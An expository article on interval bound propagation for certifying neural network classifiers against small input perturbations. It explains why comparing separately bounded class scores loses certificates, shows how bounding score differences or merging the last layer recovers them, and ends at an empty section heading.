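# Why box bounds on network outputs understate classifier robustness, and how classifier design can sharpen them

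## How box bounds certify a classifier

A robustness certificate for a neural network classifier is a proof that no change to a given input, up to a stated size, can alter the class the network assigns to it. Researchers want such proofs because of adversarial examples, which are inputs altered so slightly that a person sees no difference but the network misclassifies them. Interval bound propagation (IBP) is one of the least compute-intensive ways to obtain a certificate. It computes a lower and an upper bound for every number inside the network, layer by layer, ending with bounds on the score of each class. If the lower bound for the correct class is above the upper bound for every other class, no change of the stated size or smaller can alter the prediction.

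The method never certifies an input that a change of the stated size could push into another class. But it also fails to certify many safe inputs, so it understates how robust a classifier is. Some of this shortfall builds up inside the network, and the rest comes from the final comparison, which pairs the worst case for one score with the worst case for another even when no single input produces both.

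### Scores, perturbations and the exact problem

A feed-forward network is a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies its input vector by a weight matrix W, adds a bias vector b, and applies an activation function to each coordinate. The most common activation is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others unchanged. The last layer usually has no activation and outputs one score (or logit) per class. If h is the input to this layer, and w_k and b_k are the weight row and bias for class k, then the score of class k is y_k = w_k·h + b_k. The network predicts the class with the highest score. Many networks then convert the scores into probabilities, but this preserves their order and so doesn't change the prediction. Ties need a convention, such as picking the class with the lowest index (Bollig (2026), *Verification of Neural Networks*). Certificates don't need one because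 they require the predicted class to score strictly higher than every other class.

An attacker is usually assumed to be able to change each input coordinate by at most ε, the perturbation radius. For images with pixel values between 0 and 1, ε = 8/255 means each pixel can change by up to 8 of the 255 brightness steps, independently of the others. The allowed inputs therefore form a box, with a separate lower and upper limit for each coordinate. A network is robust at an input x for radius ε if it predicts the correct class t everywhere in the box around x.

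In a survey of the field, Li, Xie and Li (2020), in *SoK*, state the exact problem as a set of minimisations, one for each rival class j:

M_j = the minimum of y_t(x′) − y_j(x′) over all inputs x′ in the box around x.

If every M_j is positive, the network classifies every input in the box correctly. If some M_j is negative, the input where that minimum occurs is an adversarial example.

Computing M_j is hard because of the ReLUs. If we fix whether each ReLU's input is negative (the unit is off) or positive (the unit is on), the network becomes a linear function and the minimisation becomes a linear program, which computers solve efficiently. But if the perturbation can switch n units on or off, there may be up to 2^n patterns to check, which is more than 10^15 for fifty units. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, showed that the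 underlying decision problem is NP-complete, which means that every known algorithm takes exponential time in the worst case. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) proves the same for ReLU networks only four units wide. Approximating the answer is also hard. As Li and colleagues report, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee to certify even a fixed fraction of the radius that exact verification would certify.

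Exact verifiers can still handle networks of moderate size. Most work by branch and bound: they split the problem on units whose state is uncertain, compute quick bounds for each branch, and drop the branches that those bounds settle. α,β-CROWN, which won the field's 2026 competition, does this on graphics processors. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) write that verification as a whole "remains an open problem". They report that the time limits within one benchmark may add up to six hours, or 3.6 minutes for each of 100 inputs. A network computes an ordinary prediction in a tiny fraction of that time.

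### Carrying a box through the network

Box propagation is fast but inexact. As the input ranges over its box, the vector at each later layer ranges over a set with a complicated shape. IBP encloses that set in a new box and uses only the box from then on. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) gives the formulas in the form most later work uses.

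Describe a box by its centre m and its radius r, both vectors, so that coordinate i lies between m_i − r_i and m_i + r_i. Any vector in the box has the form m + d, where each d_i lies between −r_i and r_i. A linear layer sends it to

W(m + d) + b = (W m + b) + W d.

The first part is constant. In the second part, output coordinate k receives the sum of W_ki d_i over all i. That sum is largest when each d_i takes its full size r_i with the same sign as the weight W_ki, and the value it then reaches is the sum of |W_ki| r_i. It is smallest when all the signs flip. So the new box has

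centre W m + b and radius |W| r,

where |W| is the matrix W with every entry replaced by its absolute value. For each output coordinate on its own these limits are exact: some vector in the incoming box attains them.

An increasing activation function is simpler still. A larger input never gives a smaller output, so applying the function to the two ends of an interval gives the ends of the new interval. For example, ReLU turns the interval from −0.1 to 0.3 into one from 0 to 0.3.

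An example network has two inputs, one hidden layer of two ReLU units, and two classes. The input is x = (0.6, 0.4) and the radius is ε = 0.1. Before the ReLU, the first hidden unit computes x_1 − x_2 − 0.1 and the second computes 2x_1 + x_2 − 1.

| | First unit | Second unit |
|---|---|---|
| Centre, W m + b | 0.6 − 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.1 | 1.2 + 0.4 − 1 = 0.6 |
| Radius, \|W\| r | 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2 | 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3 |
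| Limits before ReLU | −0.1 to 0.3 | 0.3 to 0.9 |
| Limits after ReLU | 0 to 0.3 | 0.3 to 0.9 |

The box around the hidden vector h now has centre (0.15, 0.6) and radius (0.15, 0.3). Suppose the correct class has score y_t = h_1 + 2h_2 and its rival has score y_j = h_1 − h_2. The same two formulas bound y_t between 0.6 and 2.1, and y_j between −0.9 and 0.

Box propagation takes about as much computation as two forward passes through the network. An ordinary prediction multiplies by W once in each linear layer, while box propagation multiplies twice, by W for the centre and by |W| for the radius. (Tracking the two ends of each interval directly would take four multiplications, which is why Gowal and colleagues switch to centres and radii at the linear layers.) The same rule covers convolutions, which are also linear. A developer can therefore compute the bounds for every example at every step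 of training and push the network towards weights that keep the boxes small. Boxes are important mostly because of this use in training. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) note in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* that methods built on boxes still give the best results in training for certificates, though other bounds are much tighter.

### The separate-score test

Once propagation has given each score y_k a lower limit l_k and an upper limit u_k, the separate-score test certifies the input if

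l_t > u_j for every rival j.

The test is sound, meaning that it never certifies an input at which the network is not robust. The proof has two steps. First, the true values stay inside the boxes: the input lies in its box by assumption, and whenever the vector entering a layer lies in its box, the formulas ensure that the vector leaving the layer lies in the next one. Second, for any allowed input x′,

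y_t(x′) ≥ l_t > u_j ≥ y_j(x′),

so the correct class beats each rival there. George, Cruden and colleagues (2026), in *TorchLean*, have written both steps in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every line of a proof. In the small network above, l_t = 0.6 and u_j = 0, and the input is certifiably robust at radius 0.1.

The test can fail even when no adversarial example exists. If the radius in the example is raised to 0.16, the hidden limits become 0 to 0.42 and 0.12 to 1.08. The lower limit of the correct score falls to 0.24 and the upper limit of the rival rises to 0.30, so the test fails. But no attack exists, because the true lowest value of y_t over the allowed inputs is 0.34 and the true highest value of y_j is −0.02, both at the input (0.44, 0.24). A failed certificate may mean that an adversarial example exists or only that the bounds are too loose, and the test cannot distinguish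 the two. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) calls a method complete if it confirms a property whenever the property is true. By that definition, box propagation with the separate-score test is incomplete, though it is sound.

The failure at radius 0.16 came from looseness in the hidden-layer box. The first hidden unit reaches 0.42 only if x_1 is at its upper limit, and the second falls to 0.12 only if x_1 is at its lower limit. No input does both, but the box around h still contains the point (0.42, 0.12), which produces the rival's upper limit of 0.30. The box includes this point because it records only the range of each coordinate, not how the coordinates vary together. In a deep network, the excess width carries over from each layer to the next, and each layer adds more.

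The separate-score test would be conservative for a second reason even if the bounds on every score were exact. It compares the correct class's lowest score with the rival's highest, but a single perturbation changes all the scores together, and these two extremes often occur at different inputs. How much the test understates robustness as a result depends on how much the weight rows w_t and w_j have in common.

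Two small experiments by George and colleagues give a rough sense of the scale. The first used a linear classifier of handwritten digits. It classified 349 of 360 test images correctly, and the separate-score test certified 318 of the 360 at ε = 0.02. The classifier has no hidden layers, so hidden-layer looseness cannot explain the difference of 31 images. Some of them may be open to attack, and others may be robust but uncertified because the test compares separately bounded scores. The two totals do not show how many fall into each group. The second experiment used 30 verification problems on MNIST digit classifiers with hidden layers. Plain boxes proved none of them. A method based on linear relaxation, which tracks how neurons vary together, proved 13, so in at least those 13 the property held and the boxes were too wide to show it. That method also bounds the score differences directly,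 so the gap of 13 combines looseness from the hidden layers with looseness from comparing separate scores.

### Four measures of accuracy

Research papers summarise a classifier's robustness on a test set, and they use several percentages that are easy to confuse.

- Clean accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly when nobody has altered them.
- Accuracy under attack is the share that it still classifies correctly after a particular attack algorithm has done its best within the radius ε.
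- True robust accuracy is the share at which the network is correct on every input in the box.
- Certified accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly and that some sound method certifies.

They always fall in the same order:

certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack ≤ clean accuracy.

Every certified input is truly robust, because the method is sound. Every truly robust input survives any attack, and every input that survives was classified correctly to begin with, provided that the attack includes the unaltered input among its candidates. We want to know true robust accuracy, but nobody can compute it for large networks. Accuracy under attack gives an upper bound on it, and certified accuracy gives a lower bound.

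The upper bound on robustness that comes from attacking the network can be misleading, because an attack can miss perturbations that change the classification. The standard attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeatedly moves the input a small step in the direction that most increases the network's error, and returns it to the box whenever it leaves. Gowal and colleagues show an image of an eight for which PGD, with 200 steps and ten random restarts, found no perturbation at ε = 0.1 that changed the classification. An exhaustive search then found an allowed perturbation that made the network classify the image as a two.

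The gap between the two bounds depends heavily on how the network was trained, as the benchmark *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024) shows. *CTBENCH* trained the same architecture in several ways, including on examples produced by PGD and on a loss computed from IBP boxes. CIFAR-10 is a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes.

| Dataset and radius | Training | Clean | Under attack | Certified |
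|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ε = 0.3 | PGD | 99.43% | 93.83% | about 0 |
| MNIST, ε = 0.3 | IBP | 98.54% | 94.30% | 93.80% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 | PGD | 88.67% | 72.41% | about 0 |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 | IBP | 67.49% | 56.10% | 55.99% |

For the IBP-trained CIFAR-10 network, true robust accuracy lies between 55.99% and 56.10%, which all but settles it. For the PGD-trained network it lies somewhere between roughly zero and 72.41%. That network may well be the more robust of the two, but nobody has proved it. The zeros are estimates: the verifier certified none of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each, and Mao and colleagues stopped there. The verifier was also a complete one based on branch and bound, not the separate-score test, which can only certify the same inputs or fewer. A certified accuracy always belongs to a network together with a method of certification, and a better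 method can raise it without touching a single weight. (The clean and certified figures are no longer the best on record, since Kaulen and colleagues have found better settings for several of these training methods.)

### What a certificate leaves open

A certificate covers one kind of change, up to one size, around one input. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position*, a paper on certified robustness and security, that users are likely to think it guarantees much more. Their central point is that a certificate bounds the distance to the nearest change of class but doesn't show whether the current class is right. A classifier that gives the same answer to every input would be certified everywhere. Certified accuracy avoids this problem because researchers know the true labels of the test set, but someone running a deployed system doesn't know the true labels of its inputs.

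It also follows that an input an attacker has already altered can carry a valid certificate for the wrong class. This can happen when the attacker moves the input by more than ε, which can put it well inside another class's region, where the certification check passes. If the alteration is no larger than ε, the original input lies inside the certified box around the altered one, so the network gives both the same class. *Is Certifying $\ell_p$ Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023), a defence of the field, considers a system that runs the check on each incoming input and declines to answer when it fails. The paper proves that no input that passes is an adversarial example, but this guarantee covers only alterations up to ε. Cullen and colleagues accept the guarantee for attackers who stay within that radius, but doubt that real attackers will.

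Many attacks do not fit this description. Slightly rotating or shifting an image can change individual pixels by far more than ε, and so can painting over a few of them. Tampering with the training data, for instance to plant a hidden trigger, happens before there is a finished network to certify, and Sosnin and colleagues point out that existing certification algorithms do not directly apply to it. Certificates may even help an attacker who can see them, since they mark regions not worth searching, so Cullen and colleagues would show them only to people with trusted access to the model.

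The last gap is that the soundness proof assumes exact arithmetic, whereas real hardware rounds results in ways that depend on the precision and the order of operations. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) deliberately built malicious networks that detect these differences and change their behaviour in response. Every verifier they tested gave wrong results on such networks. For an ordinary network, rounding is a danger only for inputs where l_t exceeds u_j by no more than the rounding error. A developer can guard against this by requiring a small positive gap that covers the error or by rounding every limit outwards, provided the error estimate fits the machine that will run the network.

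## Why bounding scores separately loses certificates, in a two-class example

Take a classifier with two classes and two units in its last hidden layer. Suppose that box propagation has placed the first unit, h_1, between 1 and 3 and the second, h_2, between 0 and 1. Class 1 is correct, and the scores are

y_1 = 2h_1 + 0.5h_2 + 1

y_2 = 1.5h_1 − 0.5h_2.

Both scores are linear in h, so their extremes lie at corners of the box.

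| Corner (h_1, h_2) | y_1 | y_2 | y_1 − y_2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| (1, 1) | 3.5 | 1 | 2.5 |
| (3, 0) | 7 | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| (3, 1) | 7.5 | 4 | 3.5 |

The score y_1 runs from 3 to 7.5, and y_2 runs from 1 to 4.5. The separate-score test compares the lowest y_1 with the highest y_2, gets 3 − 4.5 = −1.5, and fails. But class 1 wins at every corner. Subtracting the scores before looking for the worst case gives

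y_1 − y_2 = 0.5h_1 + h_2 + 1,

which is smallest at (1, 0), where it equals 1.5. The difference test therefore certifies the input.

In the failed comparison, the correct class's score of 3 occurs only at h_1 = 1 and the rival's score of 4.5 only at h_1 = 3, so the two cannot occur together. Raising h_1 from 1 to 3 adds 3 to the rival's score but 4 to the correct class's, which widens the correct class's lead.

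### How much the separate-score test loses

The two tests differ by an amount that depends only on the last layer's weights and the radii of the hidden box. Write w_ti for the weight of the correct class t on hidden unit i, and w_ji for the weight of a rival j on the same unit. From the box formulas, the lowest score of class t is w_t·m + b_t minus the sum of |w_ti| r_i, and the highest score of class j is w_j·m + b_j plus the sum of |w_ji| r_i. The separate-score test therefore checks the sign of

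S_j = (w_t − w_j)·m + b_t − b_j − Σ (|w_ti| + |w_ji|) r_i,

where the sum runs over the hidden units. The difference y_t − y_j is itself a linear function of h, with weights w_t − w_j, so the same formulas give its lowest value over the box:

D_j = (w_t − w_j)·m + b_t − b_j − Σ |w_ti − w_ji| r_i.

The centres and biases cancel when we subtract one from the other, and the loss for the pair is

D_j − S_j = Σ r_i (|w_ti| + |w_ji| − |w_ti − w_ji|).

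If w_ti and w_ji have opposite signs, then |w_ti − w_ji| equals |w_ti| + |w_ji| and unit i contributes nothing. If they share a sign, |w_ti − w_ji| is the larger absolute value minus the smaller, and the bracket comes to twice the smaller one. So the loss is

2 Σ min(|w_ti|, |w_ji|) r_i, summed over the units where the two weights share a sign.

In the example, h_1 has radius 1 and weights 2 and 1.5. It contributes twice the smaller weight times the radius, or 2 × 1.5 × 1 = 3. The weights on h_2 are 0.5 and −0.5, which have opposite signs, so h_2 contributes nothing. The total of 3 is the difference between the lower bound on the margin when the scores are bounded separately, −1.5, and when they are bounded together, 1.5.

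The loss is never negative, so the difference test certifies every input that the separate-score test certifies. It also certifies inputs that the separate-score test misses, namely those where D_j is positive for every rival but no larger than the loss for at least one of them. This probably happens most often between similar classes. If two classes rely on the same hidden features, their weight rows are similar, which makes the loss large, and the correct class's lead is often small.

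Suppose the weights in the two rows are independent draws from one normal distribution centred on zero, as they often are before training. Then the average of |w_ti| + |w_ji| is √2 times the average of |w_ti − w_ji|, so the separate-score test deducts about 41% more for the perturbation than necessary.

Research papers use the name IBP for both tests. Kaulen and colleagues define it as a method for finding lower bounds on the vector of score differences. *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (2024) also bounds the differences, by folding the subtraction into the last layer. The robustness theorem that George and colleagues checked in Lean instead starts from separate bounds on each score. Two certified accuracies labeled IBP may therefore come from different tests, and the one from separate score bounds cannot be higher than the other.

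### Adding the same function to every score

A classifier's predictions depend only on the differences between its scores. Adding the same function of h to every score leaves these differences, and so the predictions, unchanged, but it changes the separate bounds on each score.

In the example, add s·h_1 to both scores, where s is any positive number. The lowest y_1 becomes 3 + s, because its worst case has h_1 = 1. The highest y_2 becomes 4.5 + 3s, because its worst case has h_1 = 3. The separate-score test now gives

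(3 + s) − (4.5 + 3s) = −1.5 − 2s.

With s = 10 the result is −21.5, and it falls without limit as s grows. The classifier makes the same decisions for every value of s, and the difference test always gives 1.5.

Training with cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers, does not remove this shared part. The loss is ln(1 + Σ exp(y_j − y_t)), summed over the rivals, so it also depends only on differences between scores. Its gradients with respect to the weight rows sum to zero, so under plain gradient descent the sum of the rows keeps its random initial value. A penalty on large weights would shrink the shared part, but without one, the result of the separate-score test depends partly on the random initial weights.

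A shift can also help. With s = −1.5, the example's scores become 0.5h_1 + 0.5h_2 + 1 and −0.5h_2. The first is at least 1.5 and the second is at most 0, so the separate-score test now gives the full 1.5. Any s from −2 to −1.5 works equally well, because the two weights on h_1 then have opposite signs or one of them is zero.

With three classes, one fixed shift can still remove the loss for every pair. Subtracting the middle of the three weights on each hidden unit from all three leaves one weight at zero and the other two on either side of it. This fails with four classes because, if the four weights on a unit are all different, any shift leaves at least three of them nonzero, and two of those must share a sign.

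The way out is to let the shift depend on the class being certified. Subtract the correct class's whole score, y_t, from every score. The correct score becomes 0 at every input, each rival's score becomes y_j − y_t, and the separate-score test now asks whether

0 > the highest value of y_j − y_t, for every rival j.

This is the difference test with the signs reversed. (In work on implicit networks, whose hidden state solves a fixed-point equation, the vector of differences between the correct score and the others has the name relative classifier variable.)

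### Why a box around the differences is enough

The difference test also puts a box around the score differences. With ten classes, it bounds each of the nine differences separately. This might seem to cause the same problem as bounding the scores separately, since the worst cases for two rivals usually occur at different inputs.

Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023) prove in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Lemma 3.1) that the tightest box around the differences y_j − y_t loses no certificates. This is the smallest box that contains every value the differences take as the input ranges over its own box. For any continuous classifier, class t is the sole winner at every allowed input if and only if all the box's upper limits are negative.

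If the upper limit for rival j is negative, then y_j − y_t is negative at every allowed input, so t always beats j. Conversely, suppose that t wins at every allowed input. The difference y_j − y_t is continuous and the allowed inputs form a closed, bounded box, so the difference reaches its upper limit at some allowed input. Class t wins at that input too, so the limit is negative. Without continuity, the difference could approach zero without reaching it, and the limit would be zero even though t always wins.

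An output is correct when every difference y_j − y_t is negative. If we use these differences as coordinates, the condition applies to each coordinate separately, so a set of outputs satisfies it exactly when the tightest box around the set does. If we use the scores as coordinates, the condition y_t > y_j compares two coordinates, and its border y_t = y_j is diagonal. A corner of the box can then cross the border even when the set inside does not.

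Suppose that each hidden unit in the two-class example depends on its own input coordinate, so that allowed inputs produce every vector in the hidden box. Then 3 to 7.5 and 1 to 4.5 are the tightest possible limits on the scores, but they still don't prove robustness because the ranges overlap. The tightest limits on y_2 − y_1 are −3.5 and −1.5, which prove robustness because both are negative.

The original classifier is robust, but any sound test that uses only the score box has to reject it, because a classifier that isn't robust can have the same box. If we keep y_1 and replace the rival's score with 6 − 1.5h_1 − 0.5h_2, the new score also runs from 1 to 4.5, so the tightest box around the scores is unchanged. But at h = (1, 0) the correct class's score is 3 and the rival's is 4.5, so the new classifier is wrong there and the test has to reject both.

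The same reasoning applies to attacks. *TAPS* (2023), a paper on training methods, points out that searching for the input with the highest cross-entropy loss may not find a misclassified one. Suppose there are two rival classes. At one input, both score 0.1 below the correct class, and the loss is 1.03. At another, one scores 0.1 above the correct class and the other scores 3 below it, and the loss is only 0.77. A search for the highest loss selects the first input, which the network classifies correctly, and misses the error at the second. *TAPS* instead runs a separate search for each score difference and combines the worst values found. Those values may not all occur at a single input, but by the lemma this doesn't matter.

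The lemma doesn't make certification easier, because the tightest upper limit on y_j − y_t is −M_j, which is hard to compute for a deep ReLU network. Box propagation followed by the difference test gives D_j, which is at most M_j and often well below it.

For a classifier with no hidden layers, the two are equal, because h is then the input itself and its box is exact. On the linear digit classifier of George and colleagues, the separate-score test left 31 correctly classified images without a certificate. The difference test would settle all 31, up to rounding. Any image it certified would be robust, and each of the others would have an allowed change that brings another class's score at least level with the correct class's score.

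### Dividing the gap in published examples

The total shortfall of the separate-score test for a pair of classes splits into two parts:

M_j − S_j = (M_j − D_j) + (D_j − S_j).

The first part is the looseness from the hidden layers, and the second is the loss from bounding the scores separately. The split differs widely between two small networks from the literature.

In *Safety and Trust in Artificial Intelligence with Abstract Interpretation*, Singh, Laurel and colleagues (2025) analyze a network with two inputs, two ReLU units and two classes. The input is (0.3, 0.4) and the perturbation radius is 0.3. Box propagation bounds the ReLU outputs, with h_1 between 0.1 and 1.3 and h_2 between 0 and 0.5. The correct class's score is h_1 + h_2 + 0.5, which lies between 0.6 and 2.3, and the rival's is 2h_1 − h_2 − 1, which lies between −1.3 and 1.6. Box analysis fails to prove robustness because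 the correct class's lower bound, 0.6, is below the rival's upper bound, 1.6.

Two more precise methods also fail when they bound the scores separately, but succeed when they bound the difference between the scores. The first uses zonotopes, which are shapes that record how the neurons vary together. Its ranges for the two scores overlap, at 0.56 to 2.05 and −1.05 to 1.64, but it proves a difference of at least 0.11. The second, based on linear relaxation, proves a difference of at least 0.2.

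Plain boxes would have been enough for a certificate if we had bounded the difference between the scores directly. That difference is −h_1 + 2h_2 + 1.5, and its lowest value over the original hidden box is −1.3 + 0 + 1.5 = 0.2. This is also the true minimum, which the network reaches at the input (0.6, 0.7), so the entire shortfall of 1.2 came from bounding the scores separately. The formula gives the same loss: h_1 has radius 0.6 and weights 1 and 2, so the loss is 2 × 1 × 0.6 = 1.2.

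The effect on the certified radius is large. Repeating the calculation for other values of ε, the separate-score test certifies this input for radii below 0.133, and the difference test for radii below 0.4. At 0.4 the two classes really do tie, at the input (0.7, 0.8), so the difference test is exact here and the separate-score test finds only a third of the true radius. (Singh and colleagues remark that box analysis could succeed at radius 0.15. With separate bounds it narrowly fails there, with 0.9 against 1.0.)

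The other network comes from *Certified Training* (Müller, Eckert and colleagues, 2022), which introduced the training method SABR and uses this network to illustrate how box propagation loses precision. Both inputs range from −1 to 1, and class 1 is correct. The paper reports that the true maximum of y_2 − y_1 is −0.3, so the network is robust, but the box bound is 0.6, which is too loose to prove it.

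The weights that *Certified Training* prints with the figure let us check where this gap comes from:

h_1 = ReLU(0.5x_1 + 0.3x_2 + 0.4)

h_2 = ReLU(0.2x_1 + 0.5x_2 + 0.4)

y_1 = 0.7h_1 − 0.3h_2 + 0.4

y_2 = −0.3h_1 + 0.7h_2 − 0.4.

The true maximum of y_2 − y_1 is indeed −0.3, at the input (−1, 1). For the box bound, h_1 lies between 0 and 1.2 and h_2 between 0 and 1.1, so y_2 is at most 0.37 and y_1 is at least 0.07. These weights therefore give a bound of 0.3, not the published 0.6, which may have come from the distance between −0.3 and 0.3. Both bounds are positive, so boxes fail to prove robustness in either case.

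The difference test does no better on this network. The two classes have weights of opposite sign on both hidden units, so the loss formula gives zero, and the highest value of y_2 − y_1 = h_2 − h_1 − 0.8 over the hidden box is again 0.3. The entire gap comes from looseness in the hidden layer, since the bound is reached at the point (0, 1.1), which no allowed input produces. As Müller and colleagues note, the hidden box is already the smallest one that contains the reachable vectors, so the looseness comes from using a box to enclose them.

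The table below shows the correct score minus the rival's for both networks. It also includes the two-input network from the introduction to box propagation, at radius 0.16, where the separate-score test failed.

| Network | True minimum, M_j | Difference test, D_j | Separate-score test, S_j | Hidden-layer looseness | Loss from separate scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues | 0.2 | 0.2 | −1.0 | 0 | 1.2 |
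| Müller and colleagues | 0.3 | −0.3 | −0.3 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Two-input network | 0.36 | 0.36 | −0.06 | 0 | 0.42 |

The certificate in the last row was lost because the hidden box was loose and the scores were compared separately, and fixing either problem recovers it. Exact limits on each score would have been enough, which is why the failure looked like a matter of the hidden box. The difference test is also enough, even with the same loose box, because the difference between the scores is 3h_2 and h_2 is at least 0.12. How much of the loss we attribute to each problem therefore depends on which we fix first. The split above fixes the comparison first, so it attributes to the hidden layers only what the difference test cannot recover.

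Bounding the scores separately also loses a little precision for the network of Müller and colleagues. Mao and colleagues reuse the figure and observe that the tightest box around the scores would be enough to prove robustness. With the printed weights, that box has a lowest y_1 of 0.29 and a highest y_2 of 0.03, so the separate-score test would pass with a margin of 0.26, which is 0.04 short of the true 0.3. But getting those limits requires solving the exact problem for each score, whereas the difference test only requires subtracting one weight row from another.

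## Merging the comparison with the last layer

In 2018, Gowal and colleagues at DeepMind built the difference test into a method for training certifiable networks. They call this step elision of the last layer, because it merges the final linear layer with the comparison and never computes a separate box for the scores. They list it as one difference from an earlier method by Mirman, Gehr and Vechev, which also trained networks on computed bounds.

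The property to prove is c·y + d ≤ 0 for every allowed input, where y is the vector of scores, c is a vector of the same length and d is a number. To compare rival class j with the correct class t, we set c to 1 in position j, −1 in position t and 0 elsewhere, and set d to 0. Then c·y is y_j − y_t, which must stay at or below 0. Other choices of c express other requirements, for example that the correct score is higher than the average of its rivals.

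Since y = W h + b, we can substitute:

c·(W h + b) = (Wᵀc)·h + c·b,

where Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns exchanged. The comparison is now a single linear function of the last hidden vector. Its weights Wᵀc are simply w_j − w_t, and its highest value over the hidden box is −D_j, the result of the difference test with its sign reversed.

The loss formula already shows that, for a pair of classes, this is never worse than the bound from separate scores. Gowal and colleagues give an inequality that holds for any c:

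highest c·(W h + b) over the hidden box ≤ highest c·y over the score box.

Every h in the hidden box gives scores inside the score box. The right-hand side is therefore a maximum over all the score vectors included on the left-hand side, plus others that no h in the hidden box produces, so it is at least as large as the left-hand side.

When there are several rival classes, each has its own vector c, and stacking these vectors as rows gives a comparison matrix. In the two-class example, class 1 is correct, h_1 lies between 1 and 3, and h_2 lies between 0 and 1. We can add a third class with score y_3 = h_1 + 2h_2.

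| Comparison | c | Wᵀc | c·b | Highest value, merged | Highest value, separate scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y_2 − y_1 | (−1, 1, 0) | (−0.5, −1) | −1 | −1.5 | 1.5 |
| y_3 − y_1 | (−1, 0, 1) | (−1, 1.5) | −1 | −0.5 | 2 |

Both merged values are negative, so class 1 has the highest score everywhere in the box. Bounding the scores separately proves neither comparison. The main drawback of merging is that the comparison matrix depends on the correct label. If class 2 were correct, the rows would be (1, −1, 0) and (0, −1, 1) instead.

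### The training loss and its schedules

Gowal and colleagues use the bounds in training as well as in certification. They form a vector of worst-case scores ŷ, in which the correct class has its lower limit l_t and each rival has its upper limit u_j, and they compute the cross-entropy loss ℓ of this vector as if the network had produced it. They then mix the result with the ordinary loss:

L = κ ℓ(y, t) + (1 − κ) ℓ(ŷ, t).

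The mixing weight κ lies between 0 and 1. At κ = 1 the loss is that of ordinary training, and at κ = 0 it depends only on the bounds. The second term falls when the correct class's lead grows or the boxes shrink, so gradient descent encourages both.

With separate limits, the worst-case loss is ln(1 + Σ exp(−S_j)), where the sum runs over the rival classes. Merging the last layer replaces each S_j with D_j. In the original two-class example, the ordinary loss at the centre of the hidden box is 0.08, while the worst-case loss is 1.70 with separate limits and 0.20 with the merged bound. Training with separate limits would therefore put effort into an input that the merged bound already certifies.

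Applying this loss at full strength from the first step doesn't work, because an untrained network's boxes are too wide to give a useful signal. Gowal and colleagues first warm up on the ordinary loss alone, then raise ε linearly from 0 to its training value while lowering κ from 1 to its final value.

| Dataset | Total steps | Warm-up | Ramp-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 60,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
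| CIFAR-10 | 100,000 | 5,000 | 50,000 |
| ImageNet, reduced to 64 × 64 pixels | 200,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |

The ramp for ε is essential. Without it, no network in the MNIST experiments at ε = 0.4 exceeded 11.35% accuracy. A classifier that labels every image a one gets exactly that score, since 1,135 of the 10,000 test digits are ones.

They also found that training at a larger radius than the one to be certified gives better results. On CIFAR-10 they train at a radius 10% larger, and the MNIST network they report at ε = 0.3 was trained at 0.4. The final value of κ is less clear. The main text recommends 1/2, but according to the appendix they tried both 0 and 1/2 and kept the better result. This may be why later papers describe the schedule differently; Kaulen and colleagues, for example, have κ falling to 0.

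The method is sensitive to these settings. In *Fast and Stable Interval Bounds Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Morawiecki, Spurek and colleagues (2020) raised ε 2.5 times faster on MNIST, and the original method no longer converged. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 4/255, they kept the original pace for ε, and the clean error fell quickly to 20%, but the method certified no test images for more than 100 epochs (passes through the training data). To fix this, they penalize the width of the box at every layer. They describe the worst-case scores with separate limits and don't mention merging. Because their penalty includes the widths of the score boxes, it also discourages movement that all the scores share, which the difference test would ignore.

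### Which bound the experiments used

Gowal and colleagues explain how to merge the last layer and, in the next paragraph, define the worst-case scores by separate limits, but they don't write out how the two fit together. The published conference version, *Scalable Verified Training for Provably Robust Image Classification* (2019), contains both passages. One can combine them by giving the correct class a worst-case score of 0 and each rival j a score of −D_j. Cross-entropy depends only on differences between scores, so this vector gives the same loss as any other with the same differences.

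One set of experiments in the appendix compares networks trained with and without merging. According to the table's caption, the error bounds in every row come from the merged layer. The list of contributions at the start of the paper also describes merging as a part of the method that improves the estimate of the worst-case scores.

It is less clear whether Gowal and colleagues merged the comparison with the last layer in another experiment, which compares box bounds with an exact solver. Its caption refers to the definition with separate limits. A copy of the code's documentation on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, lists matching certified accuracies for six of the seven results, but describes the method only as IBP. Gowal and colleagues probably merged the layer throughout and used the definition as a general name for worst-case scores, but neither the paper nor the documentation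 confirms this.

Recent papers avoid the ambiguity by defining IBP on the score differences from the start. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) introduces the vector of differences between the correct score and all the scores before describing any verifier. A verifier then finds lower bounds on that vector, and IBP is the method that takes the least computation. Kaulen and colleagues start from the same definition, as does *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (2024), which doesn't treat the merged layer as a separate improvement.

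These papers compute the training loss by setting the correct class's entry to 0 and the entry for each rival j to −D_j. De Palma explains that the result is at least as high as the true worst-case loss for any loss function, such as cross-entropy, that stays the same when the same number is added to every score and increases when a rival's score rises.

*On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* goes further and states that the two losses would be equal if the bounds on the differences were exact. This is true for two classes. With more classes, the computed loss can still be too high because the rivals' worst cases may occur at different inputs, but this does not affect the certificate. In the earlier example with two rivals, the loss was 1.03 at one input and 0.77 at the other, but combining each rival's worst case gives 1.10.

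### What merging adds to training

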